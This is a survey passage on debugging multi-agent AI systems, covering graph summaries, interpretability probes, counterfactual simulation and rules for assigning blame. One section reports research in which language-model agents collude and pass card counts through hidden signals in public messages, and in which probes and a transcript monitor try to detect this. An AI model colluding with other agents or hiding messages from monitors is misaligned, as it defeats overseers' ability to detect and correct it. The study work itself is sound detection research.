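This works only if robot III arrives in at least some of the sampled runs. If it never does, the graph contains no state in which the team has rescued the victim, so the program has nothing to compare the failures with. It then reports only that the team did not complete the task in any sampled run. If the developer has kept an earlier version of the team that worked, samples from it could provide the missing successes.

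The word "must" in these answers can also mislead, because the program has found only that the team always fought the fire first in the sampled runs. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may just have learned to deal with fires first. In the second case, the supposed precondition could itself be the fault. To find out which explanation is right, the developer would have to make the robots try the other order.

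The method was reasonably fast in tests with up to nine agents. Queries about plans that the team could carry out took at most 24 seconds, and queries about impossible plans took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes. In a study with 88 people, participants answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly, against 0.6 with a method adapted from work on single agents. The adapted method explains only the first failure and can leave out the need for a teammate. Boggess and colleagues print one sample question, and the adapted method's explanation doesn't contain enough information to answer it correctly. The study therefore shows only that people can use the extra information when they have it.

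### When each agent has its own policy

Both methods require a record of the whole team's joint states and joint actions. Agents with separate policies act on their own observations and may have no shared clock, so their records can show that robot I removed the obstacle before it rescued the victim, but not whether another robot checked the stairs before or after that. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise such teams with a *Hasse diagram*, a graph in which a link from one task to another means the first came earlier.

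Suppose that the rescue team gains a robot IV, which only checks the stairs. Each robot's record gives a sequence of tasks:

- Robot I: obstacle, victim
- Robot II: fire, obstacle
- Robot III: fire, victim
- Robot IV: stairs

The program creates one node per task and labels it with the robots that took part. It draws a link from fire to obstacle based on robot II's record, and one from obstacle to victim based on robot I's. Robot III's record adds a link from fire to victim, which the program deletes because the other two links already imply it. The stairs have no link to the other tasks, so the diagram does not specify their place in the order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the longer preprint of the same paper, proves that the diagram of a run preserves every agent's full sequence and never contradicts it.

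Answers to queries keep this uncertainty. If a developer asks when robots I and III rescue the victim, the answer would be that the team must first fight the fire and remove the obstacle, and may also need to check the stairs. To avoid missing a real dependency, the program treats each task with an unknown position as if it came before the task in the query, and marks it with "may". This can help with debugging by showing where the order is unclear from the records and better timestamps would help. But it can also lead the developer to investigate conditions that have nothing to do with the task.

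Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four grid environments. For comparison, they drew one graph per agent, showing all the task sequences that agent had followed in 100 runs.

| Environment | Agents, tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs | Conditions in a "when" answer: certain, possible | Conditions with the separate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 534 | 9, 2 | 54 |
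| Foraging | 9, 9 | 10 | 723 | 13, 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0, 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7, 6 | 7 | 265 | 8, 3 | 20 |

The program processed 100 runs in under a second in every environment. The size comparison overstates the savings, because each Hasse diagram covers one run while the separate graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue, every run produced a different diagram, so the full set of diagrams has about 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the separate graphs.

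A user would normally see only the most frequent diagrams, which is sensible if a few patterns dominate. When every diagram is different, all are equally frequent and the choice is arbitrary. Boggess and colleagues point out that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of links, but two diagrams with the same number of links can describe quite different behaviour. The warehouse result is a more obvious problem for queries, since a list of 153 possible conditions and no certain ones is of little help.

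These results come from agents that shared information during training. For agents trained independently, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports similar reductions in size, but only for smaller versions of the foraging and warehouse environments, because training did not converge in the larger ones.

In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the Hasse summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. In the second, 21 people did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of query ("when", "why not" and "what next") and took no longer to respond. The questions were about which robots can do a task or what will happen next. The group did not ask people to find a planted fault in any of its studies.

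### Faults in features that nobody listed

All of these methods can describe behaviour only in terms of the features or tasks on their list. Suppose robot III stops working when its battery is low, even next to the victim, and the list of features does not include battery level. Situations that differ only in battery level then merge into the same abstract state.

A developer who asks why robots I and III don't rescue the victim in a low-battery situation cannot get a valid answer, because the situation has the same listed features as those in which they do, and no formula can separate them. Asking when the two robots rescue the victim is worse, because the answer looks correct but omits the failures. The program counts a state as one in which the team acts if the team acted there even once, so it would report that the robots rescue the victim when both have detected it.

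Missing features can also make an impossible plan look possible. Suppose removing the obstacle before fighting the fire always drains robot III's battery, and the team rescues the victim only after doing those tasks in the other order. Both orders lead to the same abstract state, in which the fire is out and the obstacle is gone. The graph then contains a path from obstacle to fire to rescue that the team never completes. Boggess and colleagues state that a plan found in the graph must be feasible for the policy, but this plan would not be.

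The group's papers only partly address this problem. In the 2022 paper, Boggess and colleagues let the user choose the features, which they say should include enough information for the explanation, so the developer needs some idea of where the fault lies. The extra runs in the 2023 method add behaviour that the first sample missed, but they don't add features, and the experiments used only ten extra runs of at most 50 steps. The "may" conditions in the 2026 method deal with the unknown order of listed tasks.

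The graph does contain a useful clue. If robots I and III rescue the victim in 70% of visits to an abstract state and wait in the other 30%, something outside the list may determine which they do. The 2023 program keeps the detailed states behind each abstract one, so a developer could compare the two groups and might notice the battery levels. This would only work if the recorded state included the battery level, and some of these splits will just reflect randomness in the policy or the environment. Boggess and colleagues don't suggest using the graph this way.

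### Looking inside the agents' networks

If robot III's network receives the battery level as an input, the battery level's influence should be visible inside the network even if nobody listed it as a feature. This is a good reason to inspect the networks directly. Poupart and colleagues make a broader case for direct inspection and review methods from research on image and language models. Their position paper contains no experiments, and most of the uses it describes for teams of agents are proposals.

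*Relevance attribution* estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. One version starts with the network's score for the chosen action and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each neuron's share of the score is split among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 4 and received 6 from one input and 2 from another, it passes 3 back to the first and 1 to the second. This could expose an agent that relies on the wrong cue, such as a robot that stops at a mark on the floor instead of looking for its partner. Poupart and colleagues cite earlier work that partly automated the search for such false cues by grouping similar relevance maps. They also suggest comparing what different agents in a team respond to, but they have not tested whether this finds faults.

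A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recover a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The probe usually multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results. A developer could probe robot III's network for the victim's location. If the probe cannot recover the location, the robot may never have received or kept that information. If the probe succeeds but the robot still doesn't go there, the fault is probably in how the network chooses actions.

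Researchers have used probes to see which concepts the game-playing program AlphaZero learned during training. Poupart and colleagues propose monitoring each member of a team in the same way, but they give no example of probes finding a fault in a trained team. Someone also has to decide which fact to probe for, so probes partly share the problem of unlisted features. Sparse autoencoders may help because they learn recurring patterns in the activations without labels, although a person still has to work out what the patterns mean. Even when a probe can recover a fact, the network may not be using it.

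Learned communication is harder to decode because agents trained together may exchange lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. An investigator can group the messages by the situations in which agents send them, or compare how sender and receiver represent them internally. This could reveal a sender that uses one signal for two different situations, or a receiver that responds to a signal in the wrong way. To check what a message means, the investigator can replace it and see whether the receiver's action changes. Poupart and colleagues say only that such interventions might yield insights, and their paper doesn't demonstrate this use either.

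### Reading activations across a team of language models

There is more evidence for probes on teams of language models, though it concerns secret collusion rather than ordinary mistakes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) put one probe on each agent and combine the scores to judge whether the group is colluding. They train the probes on committee discussions in which some agents are told to collude, then apply them to other tasks without retraining.

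The combining step is necessary because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding, or how many. One rule, which Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapt from statistics, scores every possible group of suspects *C*:

S(C) = (mean score in C − mean score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

If five agents have probe scores of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the rule gives 2.0 for the top agent alone, 3.3 for the top two and 2.2 for the top three, so it selects the top two.

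Rose and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In one test, agents playing blackjack passed card counts through hidden signals in their public messages. The best combining rule for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, but no single rule was best everywhere, so picking the best one for each model inflates these scores. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with some examples of collusion to guide it, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes transferred only partially to environments from other researchers, in which agents had started to collude without instructions.

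Mohsin and Rahman suspected that such probes detect the instruction to collude, not the decision to collude. In earlier tests, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so they added agents that received it and refused. A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its negative examples, and a "decision probe" on agents that all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude.

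| AUROC for single agents | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same messages with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The stronger probe lost most of its ability when the instruction was removed. It also flagged 59% of the groups in which the colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it. Removing the instruction gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop, but the decision probe kept more of its accuracy under the same change. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision. The decision probe is not yet good enough for a practical alarm, since it caught only 45% of attempts when limited to one false alarm per hundred honest runs.

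Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the models use the pattern that the stronger probe detects. When they erased that pattern from the colluders' activations, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, while erasing a random pattern made no such difference. Adding the detected pattern to refusers did not make them collude. This kind of test is worth copying in other work with probes, because it checks whether a pattern influences behaviour at all.

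A developer who has the full trace can already read the agents' instructions, so a probe that detects them adds little. A probe could help when the goal is not written anywhere. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, so the goal was in the network's weights and not in any prompt. The stronger probe separated these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, but the test covered only ten scenarios and the probe may have picked up the style of the training replies. The threshold from the earlier tests did not carry over, and at that setting the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents.

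Any such inspection needs access to the activations of every agent, which rules out teams built on closed models that developers can only reach through an online interface. It is unclear whether inspection would help with an ordinary fault. In the Chicago example, a probe might show whether the agent that wrote the answer internally represented the weather observations as missing, but someone would first have to think to look for that.

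## What would have happened if one agent had acted differently?

In the rescue example, the program reported that the fire must come first, because the team had always fought it first. A developer can test this by putting the simulated robots back at the start, sending robots I and II to the obstacle while the fire still burns, and watching whether they can remove it. This is a *counterfactual simulation*, a rerun of a past situation with one thing changed. It has four steps:

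1. Restore the simulator to its state just before the action in question, including anything the agents remember.
2. Force one agent to act differently, or remove it.
3. Let the simulation continue, with all the other agents choosing their own actions.
4. Compare the outcome with what really happened.

The third step is the main difference from Tang and colleagues' method, in which the other agents cannot react to the change. Letting them react is more realistic, but the result then mixes the effects of the changed action and the agents' reactions to it.

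### Simulating many possible futures

Suppose a self-driving car, vehicle 0, is in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left lane and brakes hard to turn right at the next junction. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a tool for answering such questions. CEMA rolls the simulation back to a point before the lane change and runs it forward many times, using a model of how likely each vehicle is to take each action. Vehicle 0 changes lanes in only some of these runs.

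To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA describes the other vehicles' behaviour with features such as average acceleration. It then fits a simple classifier that uses these features to predict whether vehicle 0 changes lanes, and ranks them by their importance to the prediction. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares vehicle 0's average rewards in the futures with and without it. In this example, CEMA's explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because the other vehicle was slower and decelerating, and that its purpose was to reach its goal sooner.

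Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues report that CEMA identified the causes experts had named, and that people rated its explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people. The explanations also increased trust in self-driving cars, but this is not evidence that they help people find faults.

CEMA looks for correlations across the futures that the model happens to produce, rather than forcing a particular change. A car that brakes because vehicle 0 has changed lanes could therefore be mistaken for a cause of the lane change. CEMA analyses each future in slices of time, which reduces this risk if the slices are short enough.

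### How AXIS questions a simulator

CEMA's successor, AXIS, makes deliberate changes and lets a language model choose them. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the language model four kinds of query:

| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add | Adds an agent with a given starting point and goal |
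| remove | Takes an agent out from the start of the simulation |
| whatif | Makes an agent carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time |
| what | Reports what an agent was doing at a given time, without changing anything |

The manoeuvres have names such as "change left" and "stop", which the simulator translates into steering and acceleration. Language models cope badly with long lists of raw numbers, so they also receive the vehicles' recorded actions in this form. The procedure is as follows:

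1. The program converts the recorded run into text and gives it to the language model with the user's question.
2. The language model chooses a query, or replies that it needs no more information.
3. The simulator runs the query, and the program converts the resulting movements and rewards into text.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to ten rounds.
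6. The language model writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

The paper's example for the question "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" has four rounds. A second car, vehicle 2, is waiting at the junction.

| Query | Result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | It was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
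| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had followed its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | It was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

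The second and third rounds provide most of the support for this answer. Removing vehicle 1 shows that vehicle 0 would not have changed lanes without it, and keeping vehicle 0 in its lane shows what the change achieved. The last conclusion is poorly supported because the query only established that vehicle 2 was waiting. The language model should have removed vehicle 2 to test its influence.

Removing vehicle 1 also does not show whether vehicle 0 reacted to the merge or merely to having another car nearby. A better test would keep vehicle 1 on the road but stop it from merging. An explanation by the language model DeepSeek-V3 cites such a test, in which vehicle 0 carried on smoothly without changing lanes.

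The simulator helped here. When GPT-4.1 had only the recorded run, its explanation was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, although vehicle 1 was the obstacle.

### How well AXIS performed

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios involve ordinary driving, two contain a vehicle that behaves irrationally, and three contain a vehicle hidden from view. An earlier preprint of their paper (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 questions about these scenarios. Five language models answered these questions with AXIS and, for comparison, from the recorded run alone.

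A sixth language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the evaluator. It compared each explanation with an expert's account and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options each time. The figures below are from the 2026 version. (Its text lists o1 among the models, but its results are for o4-mini.)

| Language model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal accuracy | Next-action accuracy |
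|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |
| No explanation | – | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal accuracy rose for four, but next-action accuracy fell for three. The paper reports correctness gains of 7.7% to 17.8%, although the figures in its table imply roughly 7% to 21%.

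The standard errors are large, between 0.22 and 0.34 for correctness and about 0.1 for accuracy. With 22 questions, GPT-4.1's rise in goal accuracy from 0.59 to 0.73 amounts to three more correct predictions. Only Llama's gain in next-action accuracy, from 6 correct predictions to 14, is much larger than the uncertainty. Correctness improved for every model, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models shared the same questions and evaluator, so these improvements are not fully independent evidence.

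How the researchers selected the explanations is a bigger problem. For each question, they used the AXIS explanation from the round that the evaluator rated highest for correctness and user preference combined. The models averaged about five rounds, while the explanations without AXIS came from a single attempt. Picking the best-rated of several attempts would raise the correctness score even if the simulator contributed nothing. According to the preprint, prediction accuracy played no part in the selection, so the gains in goal accuracy are probably less inflated.

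The preprint also gives averages over all rounds for individual scenarios, which avoid this problem. In the lane-change scenario, correctness still rose for all five models, from 2.33 to 3.78 for GPT-4.1 but only from 4.33 to 4.36 for DeepSeek-R1.

The results were worse in the one scenario with an accident. Vehicle 1 slows down at a crossroads as if to give way, then speeds up and goes straight on, and vehicle 0 collides with it while turning. Here AXIS lowered average correctness for three of the five models. This is weak evidence because there were only two questions, but no other scenario is as close to debugging.

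Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues found that the language models mostly ignored irrational driving, apparently because they treated every vehicle as following the rules, which someone looking for a faulty agent can't do.

The researchers suggest that next-action accuracy fell for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 because these models' explanations mentioned more causes, which seemed to confuse the evaluator. If so, the test is as much at fault as the explanations. The preprint's expert account of the first scenario also wrongly describes a lane change to the right as one to the left, so the evaluator may have marked down correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that a study with human participants is still needed.

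### Effects that pass through other agents

A counterfactual simulation can show that a different action would have prevented a failure without showing that the action itself was any better. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) gives an example in which an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. In a simulation where the AI recommends treatment E instead, the patient survives. Treatment E may be better than C, or it may be so unsuitable that the clinician overrides it and chooses another treatment that saves the patient.

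The *total counterfactual effect* of recommending E is the probability that the patient would have survived, given everything recorded about the real run, minus the actual result (0, because the patient died). To find how much of this effect passes through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

| | AI's first recommendation | Clinician's actions | AI's later recommendations |
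|---|---|---|---|
| Real run | C | As recorded | As recorded |
| Altered run | E | Free to respond | Free to respond |
| Mixed run | C | Copied from the altered run | Copied from the real run |

In the mixed run, the clinician acts as if the AI had recommended E, although the AI still recommends C. Any difference between the mixed run and the real run must therefore come from the clinician's reactions. In general, for a chosen group of agents *N*, an alternative action *a*, an outcome *y* and a recorded run τ, the *counterfactual agent-specific effect* is

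ASE<sub>N</sub>(a) = P(y in the mixed run | τ) − P(y in the real run | τ)

In the mixed run, the agents in *N* repeat their later actions from the altered run, and all other agents repeat theirs from the real run.

Suppose we simulate the altered run 100 times, each time with random events consistent with the record. The clinician overrides E with another treatment, H, in 70 runs and accepts E in the other 30.

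| Clinician's response to E | Runs | Patient survives in altered run | Patient survives in mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides it with H | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepts it | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 |

When the clinician chooses H, the result is the same in the altered and mixed runs because the patient receives H in both. When the clinician accepts the recommendation, the patient receives E in the altered run. In the mixed run, the patient receives C instead and dies, as in the real run. The total effect is 0.80, of which 0.60 comes through the clinician and 0.20 from treatment E itself.

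A developer who saw only the total might change the AI to recommend E. This change would help mostly because the clinician would reject the new recommendation, so the benefit could shrink if the clinician later trusted the AI more.

Holding the AI's later recommendations fixed while letting the clinician react to E would change the reactions we want to measure, because the clinician's later decisions depend on what the AI would have recommended next. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this simpler approach can yield a nonzero effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

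The researchers tested the method on simulated patients. They trained the AI on a slightly wrong model of how well the drugs work, so that it disagreed with the simulated clinician. In runs where the patient died, they looked for single alternative actions that would have given at least an 80% chance of preventing the death. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of these actions by the AI had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The effect through the clinician fell as trust increased, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted all of the AI's actions.

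The 40% figure applies only to actions selected for their large total effect, and the clinician was a program that overrode the AI at a set rate. Still, the result shows that an apparent repair can often depend on how another agent reacts.

Subtracting one effect from the other is enough in the one-step example. For longer runs with more agents, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that first splits an action's effect into the part that passes through all later actions and the part that passes through changes in the environment. The formula then scores the contribution of each agent and each state of the environment.

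### An accurate simulator

All these answers are about the simulator, and they apply to the real system only if the two behave alike. If the simulated vehicle 1 brakes more gently than the real one did, vehicle 0 does almost as well by staying in lane, and its lane change looks unnecessary. A developer could then change a policy that was working properly.

The simulator needs accurate models of the other agents as well as of the environment. Modelling the agents is easier when they are a team trained by reinforcement learning, because the developer can load their actual policies. The developer has to model human drivers and other companies' vehicles from observation.

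Triantafyllou and colleagues studied a game where six agents try to spread out evenly across a network, and each agent acts at random with a certain probability. When the estimates of these probabilities were off by no more than 0.05, the agent-specific effects were still reasonably accurate.

The restored state can also be incomplete. AXIS reconstructs the scene from what the queried vehicle observed, so a car behind a building may be missing. An "add" query could put one there, but only if the language model generates that query. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, the prompts included a warning that some vehicles might be out of sight, yet the models either failed to identify the hidden cause or treated all the other vehicles as hidden.

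A simple check is to rerun the simulation with the same random events and no changes. If the failure doesn't recur, the simulator or the restored state is probably missing something that contributed to it.

### The same random events

Suppose treatment C saves 50 out of 100 patients and treatment E saves 60. A patient died after receiving C, and we want to know whether E would have saved them. If we simulate E with new random events, the patient survives 60% of the time. But simulating C again would also save the patient 50% of the time, so most of the apparent benefit is luck.

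To isolate the effect of the treatment, the altered run needs the same luck as the real run. The answer then depends on which patients each treatment saves:

- If E saves everyone whom C saves and ten others, it would save 10 of the 50 patients who die on C. The chance that it would have saved this patient is 20%.
- If E saves all 50 patients who die on C and ten of the others, the chance is 100%.

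The overall survival rates are the same in both cases, so we could not determine which answer is correct even with a very large trial. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects have the same problem in general, and they solve it by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible outcomes can be ordered so that a higher random draw never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the circumstances. In the example, a patient lucky enough to survive on C would then also survive on E, so the answer is 20%.

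If the original run was a simulation, the developer can avoid the assumption by saving the random draws and reusing them. Reusing the random seed may not be enough, because removing an agent also removes its draws, so every later draw may go to a different event. Giving each agent and each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers prevents this.

Nobody has a record of the random draws in a real incident, so Triantafyllou and colleagues infer which draws are consistent with the recorded run. To do this, they must assume an order of outcomes. In the network game, some wrong orders caused large errors. The general pattern in the sepsis results held under five other randomly chosen orders, but results for a single incident could be more sensitive to the choice of order.

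AXIS runs one simulation per query, and the published procedure does not specify whether random events stay the same. If they change, a single result may be partly due to chance. Edited reruns of language-model teams have the same problem because their results vary even when nothing is edited.

### Plausible alternatives

Many changes would prevent a failure without identifying a fault. Vehicle 0 would have avoided the collision at the crossroads by taking another road, but that doesn't make its route a fault. According to the psychological theory behind AXIS, people look for causes by imagining situations similar to the real one and noting what tends to occur with the outcome. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who crashes into a tree. In similar situations, the driver would crash when drunk, even without that tree, but not when sober. People are therefore more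 likely to name the drinking than the tree as the cause.

Removing an agent takes away everything it did, including the useful parts, which often makes the situation very different from the real one. A developer may then learn little about the original failure from how the other agents react. A what-if query makes a smaller change, and AXIS limits these queries to manoeuvres that are possible in the situation. A developer could limit them further to actions that were reasonable given what the agent knew at the time.

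But the range of alternatives can also be too narrow. A language model that treats every vehicle as following the rules may never test whether one broke them. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the total effect of every alternative action by every agent. This is feasible with eight treatments and twenty rounds, but much harder with continuous steering and acceleration.

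Even with good alternatives, more than one change may prevent the same failure. The collision at the crossroads would probably not have happened if vehicle 0 had waited, or if vehicle 1 had given way, as its braking suggested it would. Deciding which vehicle should have acted differently requires a rule for assigning blame as well as a simulation.

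## When can a failure be blamed on one agent?

Two of the rules researchers have written for assigning blame in language-model teams give different results for the following run. At step 1, a planner asks for a short report on a company's sales. A researcher supplies a wrong figure at step 2, a writer uses it at step 3, and a checker approves the report at step 4, which ends the run. The report would have been right if the researcher had found the correct figure, and probably also if the checker had sent it back.

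### Two definitions of the responsible step

The 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues annotated form a dataset called Who&When. Its definition of responsibility relies on the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*, keep everything before it, replace the action with a correct one, and call the new run τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>. The mistake is decisive if

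Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, in which case the earliest one counts:

(i\*, t\*) = the decisive pair (i, t) with the smallest t

In the sales report, the wrong figure at step 2 is a decisive error. The approval at step 4 is also a decisive error if a rejection would have led to a correct figure. Step 2 comes first, so the researcher is responsible.

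Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Let τ<sub>≤t</sub> be the run up to and including step *t*, and let τ′ be a feasible continuation from there. In the same notation, the responsible step is

t\* = min { t : Z(τ<sub>≤t</sub> followed by τ′) = 1 for every feasible τ′ }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at *t*\*. After step 2 the sales report can still succeed, because the checker may notice the wrong figure. The same is true after step 3. After step 4 the run is over, so the checker is responsible.

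Each definition leaves an important term ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This may mean only that later agents react to the correction, so their unrelated mistakes remain in the run. But if it means that every later agent also acts correctly, the first mistake in almost any run is decisive, because correcting it also corrects all the later ones.

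The difficult word in the definition of inevitable failure is "feasible". Language models act partly at random, so almost any later agent could happen to notice an error and fix it. If such lucky recoveries count as feasible, few failures become inevitable before the end of the run, and the last agent to act will usually be responsible. Chen and colleagues therefore consider agents' roles, and count an early mistake as recoverable if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it.

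The formal definition in their appendix doesn't mention roles, which can change which agent is responsible. Suppose the agent at step 4 is a publisher that only posts the report. Under the formula alone, the publisher is responsible because it might have noticed the wrong figure. If roles matter, nobody after step 2 had to check the figure, so the failure was already inevitable when the researcher reported it. The researcher is then responsible under both papers' rules.

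### How the annotators chose in practice

The people who labelled these datasets did not calculate the formulas. Under the Who&When guideline, three experts chose the agent they considered directly responsible, with some subjectivity allowed. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts chose the one whose mistake was most serious, and only then looked for the step. Seriousness is not part of the definition. An expert who thought the checker's approval was the worst mistake in the sales report would name the checker, although the formula gives the researcher.

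The guideline also required the experts to pick one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Every failure in the dataset is therefore labeled with exactly one responsible agent, so the labels can't be used to estimate how often failures really have one.

When an agent had searched the web, the experts visited the sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. However, Zhang and colleagues do not describe rerunning any failure with the supposed mistake corrected, so nobody knows how many of the labelled errors are decisive. The logs also record what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the responsible agent from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 failures.

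The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the agents' inputs. One of the systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules take the place of separate agents. Three annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is fairly good for such a difficult judgement, but the annotators still disagreed a lot about where a failure began.

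In two of the three systems, the responsible steps cluster near the beginning of the run, where a planner divides up the task. If these annotators had counted every lucky recovery as feasible, most of the responsible steps would be near the end, so they probably treated many early mistakes as unrecoverable in practice. Chen and colleagues also report that the responsible agents and steps are distributed much as they are in Who&When. The two groups may therefore have applied more similar standards than their definitions suggest, although this is only weak evidence because the runs are different.

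Researchers use both sets of labels to score programs that search logs for the faulty agent. When a program's answer differs from the label, the label may be wrong, or both may be defensible.

### When two agents are wrong, or none

A different sales report compares this year's figure with last year's. Researcher A supplies one figure at step 2 and researcher B supplies the other at step 3. Both figures are wrong, there is no checker, and correcting only one of them doesn't save the report. If later mistakes stay in the corrected run, there is no decisive error, so neither agent is to blame under the Who&When definition. Under the inevitable-failure rule, A is to blame, because the report was certain to fail once it contained the first wrong figure. B made the same kind of mistake but isn't blamed, only because it acted second.

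In another case, every agent follows its instructions, but the instructions conflict. The developer has told the writer to give a single figure and the checker to reject any figure without a range, so the two agents send the draft back and forth until the run reaches its step limit. There is no mistaken action to correct, unless following instructions counts as a mistake. If the agents always obey, failure is inevitable at step 1. Under the formula, the blame then falls on the planner, which did nothing wrong but acted first. The result would be similar for the Chicago team if none of its tools could read dynamic pages.

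Philosophers and computer scientists were studying such cases long before language-model teams existed. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causation* represents a situation as variables, with equations that determine how each depends on the others. In the simplest case, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. By this test, the wrong figure and the approval are both causes in the original sales report.

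The case of the two wrong figures is harder, because correcting only one of them would not have prevented the failure. The original version of the theory lets us change certain other variables when we test whether something is a cause. If B's figure had been right, the outcome would have depended on A's, so A's mistake is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. In Halpern's 2015 version, the two mistakes are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

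Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a *degree of responsibility* in 2004:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. For A's wrong figure, *k* is 1 because B's figure must be corrected first, so A's responsibility is 1/2. If ten researchers had each supplied a wrong figure, each would have a responsibility of 1/10.

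| Case | What would prevent the failure | Decisive-error rule | Inevitable-failure rule | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, then approval | Correcting the researcher or the checker | Researcher | Checker | 1 for each |
| Two wrong figures, no checker | Correcting both researchers | Nobody | Researcher A | 1/2 for each |
| Conflicting instructions | Changing either instruction | Nobody | Planner | 1 for each instruction |

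The degrees need not add up to 1, so they don't divide the failure among the agents as Shapley values would. In the first case, the researcher and the checker are both fully responsible. The causal facts give no reason to prefer one to the other, so the two datasets disagree only because they break the tie differently. One uses the first opportunity to avoid the failure, and the other uses the last. A developer doesn't need to break the tie, because both the researcher's search and the checker's procedure would benefit from improvement.

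The third case shows that what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. The conflicting instructions count as causes only because the model includes them. If the model included only the agents' actions, the writer's refusal to give a range would count as a cause, and the developer might try to repair an agent that was following its instructions.

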